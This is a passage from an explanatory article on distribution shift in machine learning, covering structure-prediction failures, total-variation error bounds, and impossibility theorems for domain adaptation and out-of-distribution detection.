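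| Protein | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Docking score | Boltz-2 predicted potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ2 receptor | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Docking had an advantage because it had helped choose the molecules. Even allowing for that, AlphaFold 3's confidence was close to useless for two of the proteins. This fits the altered-pocket tests, where the model still predicted a bound pose after binding had become impossible.

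### Where the exceptions come from

A similarity measure may ignore the features that determine the answer. Sequence identity barely changes when 11 amino acids are altered, and two ligands can have different fingerprints even though they make the same contacts. A better measure can remove some of these exceptions. The stricter version of pocket coverage, which counts only identical amino acids, would at least fall for the altered CDK2 pockets.

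A model may also have learned a rule that holds far beyond its examples, in which case distance from them doesn't make its answers wrong. A program that has learned to double numbers from examples between 1 and 10 will also be right about 1,000. The recursive language model of Yang and colleagues came close to this, solving expressions more than five times as long as its training examples. The training data alone can't show whether a model will succeed this way, because several rules usually fit the data but give different answers elsewhere.

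Another cause is concept shift, which can occur when a pose depends on something outside the model's input, such as a neighbouring copy of the protein in the crystal. Kim and colleagues describe a large, flexible Mac1 ligand that rests partly against such a neighbour. Every method misplaced it, although AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 gave their predictions high confidence scores. Every method correctly placed a small, rigid ligand with comparable potency and similarity to the training data.

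Strictly speaking, altering the CDK2 pocket is a covariate shift, because the laws of physics are the same and the input includes the new amino acids. But for a model that relies on the protein's family and gives little weight to those amino acids, the input is effectively unchanged while the correct answer is different, as in concept shift. So whether a change acts as covariate shift or concept shift can depend on which features the model uses.

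### How much can the error grow?

Theorists have tried to limit the error on new data using the distance between whole distributions. One such distance is total variation:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

Here $P$ is the old distribution, $Q$ is the new one, and $A$ can be any set of cases, where a case is an input with its correct answer. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no cases in common.

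Now let $A$ be the set of cases that the model gets wrong. Its probability is the model's error, and it can't differ between the two distributions by more than the total variation, so

$$\text{error}_{new} \leq \text{error}_{old} + \text{TV}(P,Q)$$

If a model has an error of 5% on held-out data and the distance to the new data is 0.3, its error on the new data can be at most 35%. It could also be 0%, so a large distance doesn't imply that the model will fail.

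The distance must account for changes in the labels as well as the inputs. In the earlier example of swapped "cat" and "dog" labels, the distance between the inputs is 0, but a good classifier's error rises from almost 0 to almost 100%. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) therefore gives a bound with one term for the change in inputs and another for the change in labels. Measuring the second term requires labels from the new data.

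The bound is loose because it has to hold for every model and every shift of a given size, so it must cover the worst case, in which all the extra probability falls on cases the model gets wrong. In the earlier two-group example, the unfamiliar share rose from 10% to 50%, which is a distance of 0.4 if nothing changes within each group. The old error was 9%, so the bound was 49%, but the actual error was 25%. If the model had been 95% accurate on both groups, the error would have stayed at 5% and the bound would have been 45%.

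Total variation also counts differences that don't matter to the model. If a hospital starts printing a small date in the corner of every X-ray, no new image could have come from the old set, so the distance is 1 and the bound is useless. Small changes also add up across measurements. Shifting one normally distributed measurement by 0.2 standard deviations gives a distance of 0.08, while shifting 100 independent ones by the same amount gives 0.68.

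DataAlchemy shows that the distance between training and test data can be a poor guide to whether a model will fail. Fine-tuning on a few examples repaired the failure on a pair of operations missing from the training data, but lowered the distance only from 1 to 0.99985.

The distance is also hard to measure. Given an equal mix of old and new cases, the best possible classifier can tell them apart with an accuracy of

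$$\frac{1 + \text{TV}}{2}$$

An actual classifier that is right 65% of the time on a large held-out sample therefore indicates a distance of at least 0.3. The bound requires a maximum distance, but this is a minimum, because a better classifier might find more differences. Some theorists instead use a distance that counts only the differences that models of the kind in use can detect, which they can estimate from unlabelled data. Their bound then has an extra term, the combined error of the single best model for both datasets, which nobody can measure without new labels.

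### Why the bound needs held-out data

The bound of Zhao and colleagues, which they offer as a foundation for their experiments with letter puzzles, is

$$R_{test} \leq \hat{R}_{train} + 2B\,\text{TV} + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$R_{test}$ is the expected loss on new data, $\hat{R}_{train}$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The factor of 2 is unnecessary when the loss lies between 0 and $B$. With a training error of 5% and a distance of 0.3, this factor raises the limit from 35% to 65%, before the last term is added.

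The last term allows for chance in the sample. With 10,000 examples and a 5% chance that the bound fails, it adds 1.2 percentage points. But the formula behind it, Hoeffding's inequality, applies only to a model chosen before the sample is drawn. Training breaks this condition because it fits the model to those examples.

Suppose a model memorises 10,000 examples and guesses between two labels on everything else. Its training error is 0%, so with no shift, the bound would limit its error on new cases to 1.2%, when the true figure could be 50%. The bound becomes valid if the average loss is measured on examples that weren't used to train or choose the model. Another option is to add a term for how flexible the models are, as Tian does, but for large neural networks such terms are often too big to be useful.

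Zhao and colleagues also derive a "failure threshold", beyond which the chance of success falls exponentially as a task contains more new elements. This follows from assuming that each new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below 1. If every factor is 0.5, three new elements cut the chance to an eighth. The decline in this model begins with the first new element, so the theorem doesn't identify a distance at which failure starts.

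### What the impossibility theorems prove

Domain adaptation means learning from labelled data of one kind to make predictions about another kind. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that researchers often make about it:

- The old and new inputs have similar distributions.
- Some model of the kind in use has a low error on both datasets.
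- The correct answer for each input stays the same, as in covariate shift.

"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" (Ben-David et al., 2010) examines three assumptions: the training inputs and new inputs have similar distributions, at least one predictor in the chosen class has low error on both datasets, and the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. It proves that if either of the first two fails, the remaining assumptions can't guarantee success for any method that has no labels from the new data.

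New inputs have to be similar to the training inputs. If all the training patients are under 40 and all the new ones are over 60, two models can agree on every training patient but disagree on every new one.

Even when two datasets look alike to a certain kind of model, a model trained on one can fail on the other if no model of that kind works on both. Suppose the old patients in a blood test study all have whole-number results and are healthy, while the new patients all have results halfway between whole numbers and are ill. The model can only apply one cut-off, calling everyone above it ill. Any cut-off divides the two groups in nearly the same proportions, so cut-offs can barely distinguish their distributions. No healthy patient has the same result as an ill one. Yet a cut-off that is right about all the old patients is wrong about all the new ones.

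*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that more data may not help. Even under strong assumptions such as covariate shift, the number of examples needed to guarantee successful adaptation can grow without limit unless the developer has strong prior knowledge about the task. These worst-case results don't show that adaptation will fail on a particular pair of datasets, and it often works.

Similar theorems apply to detecting unfamiliar inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) calls detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones, always gets close to the best detector available to it. The paper proves that no algorithm can do this if the familiar and unfamiliar data can have any distributions and the algorithm has more than one detector to choose from.

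The main obstacle is overlap, which *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) defines as a region, with nonzero probability, where both familiar and unfamiliar inputs can occur. In the earlier density example, familiar values centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2, so a good detector should flag a new value of 2. If the unfamiliar values centred on −2 instead, the detector should accept 2. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can be right in both.

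Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, familiar data may not be enough to choose the best detector. Suppose familiar values lie between 0 and 1 or between 3 and 4, and a detector can accept only one unbroken range. If unfamiliar values are near 5, the best range is 0 to 4. If they are near 2 and make up half of all inputs, accepting only 0 to 1 is better, because it wrongly rejects half of the familiar inputs but avoids accepting all the unfamiliar ones. The familiar data are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to determine which range is better. The paper proves this more generally for detectors of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many inputs, under a mild technical condition.

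The theorems exclude only a detector that is guaranteed to work even if its developers don't know enough about the unfamiliar inputs it will receive. With that knowledge, a detector can work well. This limit doesn't depend on the weaknesses of the particular scores that Li and colleagues criticised.
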